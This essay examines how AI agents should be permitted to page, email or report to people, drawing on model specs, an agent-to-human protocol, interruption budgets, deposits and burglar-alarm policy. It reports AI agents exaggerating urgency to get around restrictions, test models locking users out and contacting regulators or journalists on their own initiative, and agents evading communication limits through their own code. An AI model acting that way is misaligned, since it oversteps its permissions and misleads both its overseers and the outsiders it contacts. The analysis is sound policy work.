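OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found a note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which rules out the side channel if read broadly.

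A restriction on what an agent may execute can't rule out asking for help. If an agent isn't allowed to reverse a release, it can tell an engineer what it has seen and suggest a reversal, and the engineer then decides. The restriction was there to make a person decide. If the agent exaggerates the outage so that the engineer reverses the release without checking, it has got around the restriction, even though it asked the same person for the same thing. The two cases differ in whether the engineer had an accurate account to decide on.

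Mowshowitz also found that models must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. A rule like that might have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had Anthropic's model been trained on it. A less helpful change lets users override the principle of controlling side effects with an explicit instruction, which they previously couldn't do. That is reasonable when the side effects are on the user's own files, but when they affect a recipient, the user is waiving someone else's protection.

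Other parts of the Model Spec give recipients some protection. One of its five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT must leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation. That rule restricts what the email reveals, so a model could follow it and still mark the email urgent.

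Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to hold actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones. It also asks Claude to be stricter about harm it does directly than about harm that comes through another person's free choice. These standards conflict in the case of the 3 a.m. page. Nobody asked the agent to send the page, so it should have been more careful, but the engineer chose to reverse the release, so the double charges count for less against the agent. This is a sensible enough way to assign blame, but it may be too lenient as a guide for an agent that acts only through other people, unless the agent also considers how little choice a page leaves someone.

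### A protocol with three triggers

In *A2H* ("Agent-to-Human"), published in February 2026, Liang, Cui and colleagues argue that agents have standard ways to find tools and other agents, but not people. They propose a register in which each person has a "Human Card" with their name, role, time zone, areas of expertise, contact details and current status. An agent that needs a database expert searches for that skill among people marked as available.

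The agent may contact someone when its confidence in its next step falls below a set threshold, when it is about to do something irreversible such as deleting a database, or when it keeps repeating the same steps or has taken too many. It can ask the person for permission, a choice between options or missing information, or it can send a notification. A request for permission stops the agent until the person answers, while a notification doesn't.

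Liang and colleagues tried this in one simulated case. An agent running on GPT-4 found a memory leak in a shop's checkout service and looked up an engineer called Bob. It couldn't tell which of two configuration files was in use, and its confidence was below the threshold of 0.8, so it asked Bob to pick one. Later it asked him to approve a restart. The paper compares this agent favourably with an ordinary chat-based one, but it lists the expected differences without measuring them.

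The triggers apply only when the agent is unsure, about to do something risky, or stuck. None covers an agent that only needs to report an outage, which is the overnight agent's whole job. The protocol has a message type for notifications but no condition for sending one. The confidence trigger also wouldn't have caught the false page, because the agent that sent it was confident but wrong.

Liang and colleagues write that agents must keep messages to people to a minimum, but the protocol has no cap on volume and no priority levels. An agent that takes 200 steps in a day and falls below the threshold on 5% of them will ask ten questions, and five such agents will ask 50. Many of these would go to the same few people, because the search favours those who have the right expertise and are marked available. Those people might soon start marking themselves as busy to avoid the questions.

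The Human Card is still a good place for the missing limits. It already holds a person's time zone and channels, and it could also let that person set the hours when agents may call, the highest priority agents may use, and how many messages to accept.

### A policy for the overnight agent

The table shows an example permission for the shop's overnight agent. The numbers are illustrative, and the shop would have to adjust them after seeing how they worked.

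| Action | What the agent may do without asking | Who can raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Payment measurements, logs, the release list and the backup timetable | The owner of the payment system |
| Change | Pause the backup job once a night | The owner of the system concerned |
| Draft | Any message, saved where the payments team can see it | No limit to raise |
| File | Five tickets a day, to the payments team, at ordinary priority | The payments team |
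| Page | The payments engineer on call, twice a night, no higher than SEV-2 | The engineers who take turns on call |
| Schedule | Suggest a time, but send no invitations | The people it wants to invite |
| Contact outsiders | Nothing | A named manager, for one message at a time |

The agent's owner doesn't appear in the right-hand column unless the owner also runs the system or is on call for it. If the owner could raise the paging limit without anyone else's approval, the limit would drift upwards for the same reasons that priority labels do. The engineers who get woken have good reason to keep the limit low, and might keep it too low, but they also have to clean up after unreported outages.

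The agent also may not page anyone until payments have been slow for five minutes or failing for one minute. The program that controls the pager checks this in the payment data rather than relying on the agent's description. The page must include the agent's own name, what the agent measured and what it doesn't know.

In the original example, a backup slowed payments at 2:58 and finished by 3:00. Under this policy, the agent sees the slowdown and can pause the backup immediately. If it does nothing, payments recover before the five minutes are up, and the pager program would refuse to send a page. The release stays in place, and no customer pays twice. The agent files an ordinary ticket saying that payments took six seconds each for two minutes while a backup ran. Someone reads it in the morning and moves the backup to a quieter hour.

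If the backup had run for ten minutes and the agent had failed to pause it, one engineer would have got a SEV-2 page at 3:03 saying that payments were slow, none had failed and a backup was running. There would have been no incident commander or public notice. The engineer could still have blamed the evening's release, but the page would have mentioned the backup, which was a likelier cause.

The shop sets a shorter wait for failures than for the other condition because time spent waiting in a real failure counts against its quarterly allowance of roughly 13 minutes. The agent would wait one minute before paging. If it waited five minutes, as it does for the other condition, a single incident would use nearly two-fifths of the allowance before anyone woke up.

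The agent could also reach its limit of two pages on a bad night. It could then add new information to the open incident, because the engineer is awake and looking at it.

### Does the agent have to say that it is an AI?

The policy makes the agent use its own name, and European law may require something similar. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that people are clearly told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This doesn't apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

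An agent that emails a supplier and replies to the answers is clearly interacting with someone. Paging an engineer once is a less clear case, because the exchange may end when the engineer acknowledges the page. The duty to disclose falls on the provider of the system, not on the shop that uses it. A provider could build in a disclosure, and a user could then bury it by instructing the agent to write under the user's name and signature. Lawyers may disagree about who is responsible in that case. Many of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed would have needed different default settings to comply.

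An email correctly labeled as written by AI can still include a false claim that the matter is urgent. The article also doesn't require the sender to disclose which agent wrote a message, who owns that agent, or how often its past warnings were right. An engineer deciding whether to get up would find those facts more useful than the word "AI".

### Silence and approval both have costs

These limits may keep an agent quiet when it should speak. An agent that has used up its tickets may be the only one to notice that a payment file is becoming corrupted. An agent should therefore always have a channel to its owner that has no cap on warnings but can't wake anyone, such as email or a log that someone reads each morning. If a problem can't wait until morning, that is an argument for broader paging permissions, which the people on call can discuss during the day.

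That channel fails if the owner is the problem, as it did for Atlas in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues. A large organisation should therefore give agents a second recipient who doesn't report to the first, such as someone in a compliance office. Some of the messages will be nonsense, but the recipient can investigate a claim before anyone outside hears it and ask the agent for its evidence.

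Requiring a person to approve every message can take more attention than it saves. Suppose an agent writes 60 messages a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, or an hour in total. If 10% of the messages are unnecessary and each would waste five minutes of somebody's time, the review saves at most half an hour. Reviewers also get tired of approving messages. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, warn that frequent approval requests lead users of coding agents to switch to an unrestricted mode.

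It makes more sense to review messages in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those sent to outsiders or marked top priority. In *AI should earn the right to hit send*, Reynar (2026), who sells software of this kind, suggests that people approve every customer reply at first, then let the agent send the types of reply it keeps getting right. This works for common messages but not for rare ones. A shop might need a SEV-1 page only twice a year, so the agent would take a decade to build up a record of 20, and if the model changed, that record would be a poor guide to how the new model behaves. Rare and serious messages may always need a person's approval or a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

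A more practical objection is that agents can bypass the scheme, as those in the AI Village could have done with their browsers. An agent that can run its own code can also send email without an official email tool. Restricting permission to communicate is therefore only as effective as the network controls that enforce it. A company that can't list the sites where an agent may submit something hasn't really limited whom the agent can contact.

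### When an agent wrote to the authorities

A fierce argument about agents contacting outsiders began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's accompanying report described tests in which Claude had access to a command line and email, was told to take initiative or act boldly, and found evidence of serious wrongdoing. Claude often acted on those instructions. In one test, it worked for a fictional drug company, found that managers were falsifying clinical trial safety data, and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration to report it. In others, it locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists.

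Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described the behaviour on social media, and many readers thought the company had built a model to inform on its customers. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour wasn't a new feature and had appeared in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. Critics replied that a company couldn't trust an assistant that might do this under any instructions. Others thought it would be stranger for a system to help conceal data that could get patients killed.

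Both sides had a point about the individual case. A human employee who reported the same fraud might well deserve praise, but would usually know the people involved and could check whether a document was a draft, a training exercise or a forgery. The fraud Claude reported was fabricated for a test, and the vending machine agent that wrote to the FBI had no real crime to report either.

False positives weaken the case for letting agents contact outsiders. Suppose agents carry out ten million office tasks in a year, and one in 100,000 involves serious fraud. The agents detect 90 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flag one in every 10,000 honest tasks. They would send regulators 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, each accusing real people and presumably marked as important. Only about 8% of the reports would be correct. These rates are invented, but a false-positive rate of one in 10,000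 would be very good, and officials who received these reports would still soon learn to distrust them.

Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this view. It says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once an AI has tried everything else, but that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. For now, Claude should basically rule out reporting to outsiders without authorisation. It may still raise concerns with the people it works for, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has given it. OpenAI's Model Spec had already told models in 2025 not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

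That policy puts people outside the company at risk, such as the patients who would take the drug, because an agent that follows it will sometimes know about a real danger and tell only the people who are causing it. A channel for reporting to an independent person would reduce that risk without letting the agent contact anyone it chooses, but a company that falsifies its trial data is unlikely to set one up.

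## Which limits on senders reduce false alarms, and what do they cost?

The overnight agent's policy allowed two pages a night and five tickets a day, but those numbers were guesses. Any limit strict enough to stop false alarms may also stop or delay a real one, so whoever sets it needs to know the size of both effects. Researchers have measured these effects for several kinds of limit, though mostly for senders other than AI agents.

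### A cap on questions

An interruption budget caps how many times an agent may interrupt a person in a task or period. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such budgets on eight language models doing customer-service work involving shop orders, flights, phone service and product searches. Each customer began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The agent could ask unlimited questions in some runs and at most one, two or three in others. Once it had used up its budget, it had to continue without further answers. Exchanges that the rules required, such as identity checks, didn't count toward the budget.

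Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike, so the researchers also calculated an attention cost. Another model rated how easy each question was to read and answer (*r*, from 0 to 20) and how valuable the answer was likely to be (*v*, from 0 to 10). A question gets a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. The cost of a conversation is a sum over all its questions:

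attention cost = sum of [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

The first bracketed term is the effort of reading the question, and the second is how avoidable the question was. A clear and useful question that scores 18 out of 20 and 9 out of 10 comes to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A muddled question about something the agent could have looked up might score 8 and 2, which comes to 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, so an agent could ask two good questions in place of that one.

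To check the formula, two people compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation the formula scored higher more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their judgments almost as well, while question length did barely better than chance. People seem to mind a pointless question more than a long one, which is mildly encouraging for agents that explain their alerts.

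The table shows the average effect of each budget, compared with unlimited questions. Task reward is the score for doing what the customer wanted.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column understates how much budgets reduce agents' scores. Agents that asked no questions still earned roughly 35 of the 49 points that agents with unlimited questions earned, because they could do much of the work without help. The last column counts only the points that questions added, and agents limited to one question lost about half of those.

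Telling agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%, much less than a hard cap did. But a cap doesn't help an agent choose its questions. When Zhang and colleagues had agents check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the attention cost fell by another 13% with little loss of reward. The same cap would be unlikely to suit both GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On phone-service tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

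Another language model played the customers, who had no other work to interrupt, and the study covers only questions within a task that somebody had requested, not unsolicited alerts. If a cap blocks a question, the customer may get a slightly worse result, but if it blocks a page, an outage may continue until morning. In the product searches, even agents with no cap discovered only 31% of the requirements that shoppers had kept to themselves, so too many questions wasn't always the main problem.

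A cap on alerts can block real alerts at the same rate as false ones. Suppose the overnight agent mistakes ten harmless dips for outages every night, and the shop limits it to two pages a night. On most nights, the cap stops eight of the ten false pages. On the night of a real outage, there are 11 candidates, and if the agent pages about them in the order they appear, the outage has only an 18% chance of being among the first two. The cap therefore stops about four-fifths of both false and real alerts. It does better only if the agent can rank the candidates by how likely they are to be real outages.

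### When is an interruption worth its cost?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule that needs no cap. LookOut, a Microsoft program Horvitz worked on, read whatever email its user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected value.

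| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open it | 100 | 20 |
| Ask first | 80 | 80 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 75%, and open the calendar if it is higher. If the user is absorbed in other work, a needless question might be worth only 60, and the program should then stay quiet until the probability reaches 33%. An agent that watches a server can similarly send a page, file a ticket or stay silent. A ticket lets it report a possible problem without treating it as an emergency.

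LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer if the email was long, because Horvitz had measured how long people like to read before they turn to their calendars. The later paper *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* described ways to estimate from data how much an interruption would disrupt a given user.

If the program's estimates were accurate, this rule would be better than a cap because it would let through every justified interruption and no others. Zhang and colleagues tried a related rule that compared what an agent expected to learn from a question with the burden of asking it. Without a cap, the rule didn't reduce the demand on people's attention at all. In a follow-up with three GPT models, all under the same cap, agents that used the rule asked less valuable questions than agents that used their own judgement. A company could use expected value to decide which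 messages go first, and keep a cap in case the estimates are bad.

### Putting money behind a message

Charging senders makes them bear some of the cost. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed attention bonds as a remedy for spam. A stranger must first put up a sum chosen by the recipient, who reads the message and then keeps the money or returns it. People the recipient already knows don't have to pay.

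The bond costs little to senders whose messages are welcome. If it is $5, a sender expects to lose 50 cents per message when recipients keep the bond for one in ten messages of that kind, and $4.50 when they keep it for nine in ten. A spam filter has to estimate from the text whether a message is worth reading, but a bond uses what the sender already knows. Loder and colleagues show that bonds can sometimes do more good than even a perfect filter. A filter blocks every message the recipient doesn't want, including some that matter a great deal to the sender and would bother the recipient only slightly. A bond lets the sender get those messages through by paying the recipient for the bother.

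However, recipients may set the price too high. Suppose the value of messages to their senders is spread evenly from $0 to $10, and each message takes up an average of $2 worth of the recipient's attention. If the recipient keeps every bond, a $2 bond is best for the two sides together, and 80% of the messages are sent. But the recipient would earn the most by charging $6, and then only 40% would be sent. Loder and colleagues give several reasons for recipients to return bonds anyway, such as a reputation for fairness that attracts useful senders. Any price could still discourage warnings, because someone who notices a stranger's problem may gain nothing by reporting it.

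Their paper is theoretical. It cites an experiment in which charging for email made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully, but recipients didn't see postage as a sign that a message was valuable. The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice objected that a bond system would cost billions to build and be "a non-stop source of fraud and scams".

Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, tested refundable deposits on AI agents. In simulated groups of 1,000 to 16,000 agents, one agent needed to find ten of the 24 agents that shared an interest. The researchers flooded every inbox with unwanted messages. When agents read their messages in order of arrival, its request reached none of the 24. When they read messages with deposits first, it reached about 60% of them, whatever the size of the group.

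The researchers deliberately sent enough junk to make reading in order of arrival fail, which makes the zero less impressive. In another test with heavy junk and no deposits, agents used a filter that sorted messages correctly 89% of the time, and requests still reached about half of the relevant agents. Deposits also stop working if spammers pay enough. A spammer who paid half the required amount gained nothing, but one who paid the full amount cancelled the benefit, and one who paid double kept the genuine requests from being read at all.

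The recipients in this study were agents, so a message they skipped had not woken anyone up. The results are relevant to sorting a crowded inbox, but they don't show that deposits would make senders more truthful, because nobody studied how senders would respond.

### Who pays when the company owns the agent?

If a company's agent pays a deposit to the company's own engineer, the money stays within the company. The agent owns nothing, and it has no reason to save the company's money unless its training or instructions give it one. The charge has to come out of the budget of people who can change the agent, usually the team that runs it.

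Suppose this team deposits $200 for each page and gets it back if the engineer agrees that the page was justified. If one page in 20 is justified, the team loses $3,800 for every real alarm, which gives it a good reason to improve the agent. With a flat fee, the team would also pay for the real alarm. But if the team pays only for false alarms, it could save the most money by turning off pages altogether, so it should also pay when the agent misses an outage.

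The engineers shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because they would then profit by calling a real alarm false. Loder and colleagues suggest sending forfeited bonds to a charity or the government for a similar reason, and a company could spend them on better monitoring. The company should also let a page through when the team's deposit fund is empty and collect the deposit afterwards. Otherwise, false alarms early in the month could empty the fund and prevent the team from reporting a real outage later.

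### Burglar alarms in Salt Lake City

Police have dealt with unreliable automatic senders for decades. Between 94% and 99% of the burglar alarms that US police respond to are false, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). A response typically takes two officers 20 minutes. Many false alarms happen because owners enter the wrong code or sensors are faulty, and in one British study insects had set off 30% of the alarms.

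Most cities fine burglar alarm owners for false alarms. *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists fines among the measures with limited effect. Owners usually get several free false alarms before the first fine, the city may collect only 60% of the money, and any early improvement tends to fade. Salt Lake City allowed four free responses a year and then charged $100 for each false alarm, but its police still answered more than 8,000 alarms a year.

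From 1 December 2000, Salt Lake City police would no longer respond to a burglar alarm until somebody had seen signs of a break-in, either on the spot or by camera. A private guard usually did this check, for about $35 a visit. The city also raised its fines and began charging for the first false alarm. Police still responded directly to panic, robbery and duress alarms, which a person sets off by hand. The police department's *Verified Response* gives these figures.

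| Year | Alarms police responded to | Valid alarms | Burglaries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 | 2,831 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 2,512 |
| 2005 | 577 | 5 | 2,172 |

Responses fell by 90% in the first year, and the department estimated that this freed 8,482 officer hours. Valid alarms fell by about as much, which could mean that the police missed real burglaries. But most of the alarms they still answered were hand-operated ones, which were exempt from the rule, so break-ins that a guard confirmed may have been recorded as something other than valid alarms. The figures therefore don't show how many valid alarms went unanswered because of the rule.

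The burglary figures are also open to argument. Burglaries rose by 16% in the first two years and were back at their old level by 2005. A trade-press column, SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, argued that crime was no lower after five years, and the raw numbers support that. Blackstone and colleagues instead estimated what would have happened without the rule, by combining data from other cities into an artificial Salt Lake City that had kept its old system. The real city had 26% fewer burglaries a year than the artificial one between 2001 and 2016. They had only nine cities to draw on, and the artificial city matched the real one poorly before 2001, so they don't claim that the rule caused the difference. It is fair to conclude that police stopped answering thousands of false alarms without a clear rise in burglary.

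Police also reached other emergencies sooner, though the sources disagree about by how much. Blackstone and colleagues report that the average time from dispatch to arrival for the most urgent calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002. The department's award entry, in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001), says it fell from five minutes to three. In the data Blackstone and colleagues used, most of the improvement came a year after the alarms stopped, and the city had also widened its main roads, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement.

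Sending a guard first probably didn't delay the response to real burglaries in Salt Lake City, because police had taken 40 minutes on average to answer an alarm, while private guards typically arrive in 6 to 15. Years of false alarms had already pushed alarm calls down the queue. An extra check causes much more delay when recipients still respond promptly, as an engineer on call does.

### Why the alarm industry objected

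The Utah Alarm Association fought such rules with a letter-writing campaign and full-page newspaper advertisements. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Utah Police Say Alarm Association’s Efforts to Halt New False Alarm Law*, the advertisements said that murder, rape and arson often accompany burglaries, and that alarms took up only 3% of police time. The companies also had sales to protect. New alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62% from the five years before the rule to the five years after. This drop matters to others besides the companies, since alarms do seem to deter burglars.

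Blackstone and colleagues estimate that the average alarm owner went from a subsidy of about $43 a year to a cost of about $61, while everyone else gained about $9. Alarm owners therefore had far more reason to turn up at a council meeting. A company that limits its agents may face the same imbalance, because the team that runs an agent will notice every blocked message, while each recipient gains only a few uninterrupted minutes.

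Milder rules met less resistance but reduced false alarms by less. When alarm companies had to try two phone numbers before calling the police, false alarms fell by roughly 25–40%. According to a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs, Seattle's programme of milder measures reduced them by about 60%. The results of verification also varied. False alarms fell by 97% within two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, where police rarely issued fines and officers could still answer alarms when they weren't busy.

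A check is also limited by the evidence it uses. The policing guide points out that an alarm owner who answers the phone may be out of town and not know what is happening at home. Listening through a microphone didn't help much either, since 82% of the alarms that companies verified this way in Salt Lake City were still false. For the same reason, the shop would gain little by having a second language model read the same two minutes of payment data. A program that tried to make a small test payment would provide new evidence within seconds.

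### When silence has to count as yes

An emergency is harder to verify when the person who could confirm it may be hurt. Apple added crash detection to its phones and watches in 2022, and that winter emergency centres near Colorado ski resorts received many automatic calls about skiers who were fine. The software had misclassified falls and sudden stops as car crashes. The device sounds an alarm and counts down before it calls, so that the owner can cancel, but skiers often didn't notice the alarm from a phone inside a thick jacket.

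Police in Salt Lake City stayed away unless someone confirmed a break-in. Crash detection can't require confirmation, because an unconscious driver can't press a button. An agent's owner also has to decide whether to require confirmation before the agent pages someone. If the agent asks for it at 3 a.m. while the owner is asleep, the system needs a rule for what to do next, which should depend on how much harm waiting until morning could do.

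The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calls to emergency lines that use an automatic dialling system or an artificial or recorded voice, unless the call is made for emergency purposes. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the act, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An agent that phones about a real fire would presumably fall under the exception. It is less clear whether the exception covers an agent that mistakenly reports a fire, which is the call an emergency centre would most want to prevent.

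### Holding messages for later

Delaying messages is less restrictive than capping them, since every message eventually arrives. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested delays on 237 smartphone users in India in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). For two weeks, an app delivered participants' notifications either as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages.

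People who got their notifications in three batches a day reported less stress, better moods and better attention than people who got them as usual. The paper's abstract contradicts itself on whether they also felt more productive, but a later post about the study, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, reports that they did. People who got no notifications at all had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. Participants rated most of the outcomes themselves, and 31% of those who started completed too few surveys to be counted.

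With that timetable, a message that arrives at a random time waits four and a half hours on average and 12 hours at worst. That is far too long for an outage but harmless for most tickets. An agent could recheck each message just before delivery and delete any about problems that have gone away. The brief slowdown in the shop's payments would then appear only as a line in a log. But marking a message urgent is the only way to skip the queue, which gives agents a reason to overuse the label, so the scheme works only if something else limits it.

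### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold stops weak alarms before anyone has to sort them. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that lowered its monitors' blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and made them wait 15 seconds instead of 10 before sounding. A patient whose oxygen stays at 89% no longer sets off an alarm, but every real low-oxygen alarm comes at least five seconds later. That delay is a minor drawback if many of the dips correct themselves in that time.

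New defaults may not be enough. In San Antonio, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues adjusted the standard limits on heart monitors and gave nurses extra training, but concluded that this didn't do enough about alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings*, 2016). This was a non-randomised pilot in a single unit, so it is weak evidence about defaults elsewhere.

Limits that fit the individual patient may work better. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, care providers reported a lower mental workload when the limits suited each patient's condition than when the monitors used the manufacturer's defaults. For the San Francisco patient whose heart rate hovered just above the alarm limit, changing the default for the whole hospital would have been a poor way to fix one patient's monitor. Agents may need similar adjustments for each service. A two-minute slowdown could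 be normal for a payment system during a backup but alarming at noon on a Saturday.

### Keeping a record for each agent

Setting any of these limits well requires knowing how an agent has performed. According to Security Magazine, Seattle's police gave each alarm company an identification number and refused to send officers if a company called without it, which let the police track each company's requests. A company could likewise require an agent's ID on every message. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record could start over with a new account. Loder and colleagues see the same weakness in blacklists of spammers.

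The most obvious measure is the share of an agent's urgent messages that proved urgent, but it can be misleading on its own. The table shows hypothetical records for two agents over three months.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent messages | 40 | 8 |
| Urgent messages that proved urgent | 30 (75%) | 7 (88%) |
| Emergencies it didn't report as urgent | 1 | 12 |
| Share of emergencies it reported as urgent | 97% | 37% |

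Agent B scored higher for accuracy but missed most of the emergencies. To find such misses, a company has to check outages that customers or staff noticed first and a random sample of events that the agent dismissed or filed as ordinary.

Recipients should decide whether a message was urgent, because the agent's team has an interest in the answer. After each message marked urgent, the recipient could choose one of four replies: it needed action now, it could have waited, nothing was wrong, or it should have gone to someone else. If nothing was wrong, the agent needs better data or a longer wait before it sends. If the message could have waited, the agent needs a clearer definition of "urgent". If it went to the wrong person, someone should correct the contact list. Recipients should judge by what the agent could have known at the time, since a page about a failure that ended a minute later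 may still have been reasonable.

The company could also record how much time recipients spent on an agent's messages for each real emergency, and how much sooner the agent detected the emergency than people would have. An agent that takes up ten hours of recipients' time for each outage it catches may be worth keeping if it catches outages an hour before anyone else would, but not if customers phone to report them at the same time.

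An agent that is right only half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of getting three alerts in a row right, so a few correct alerts don't show that it is reliable. The company can get more data on rare emergencies by staging them, for instance by making a test copy of the payment system fail and seeing whether the agent detects it. The company should keep separate scores for different kinds of alert and restart them when it changes the agent's model.

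The policing guide suggests publishing each alarm company's false-alarm rate so that customers can compare them. A paging service could show an agent's record next to each of its pages. That would help an engineer decide how carefully to check a page before acting on it, but a very poor record might lead the engineer to go back to sleep during a real outage. If only one in 20 of an agent's pages proves urgent, the engineer's company would do better to hold that agent's pages for a second check until someone has fixed the agent.
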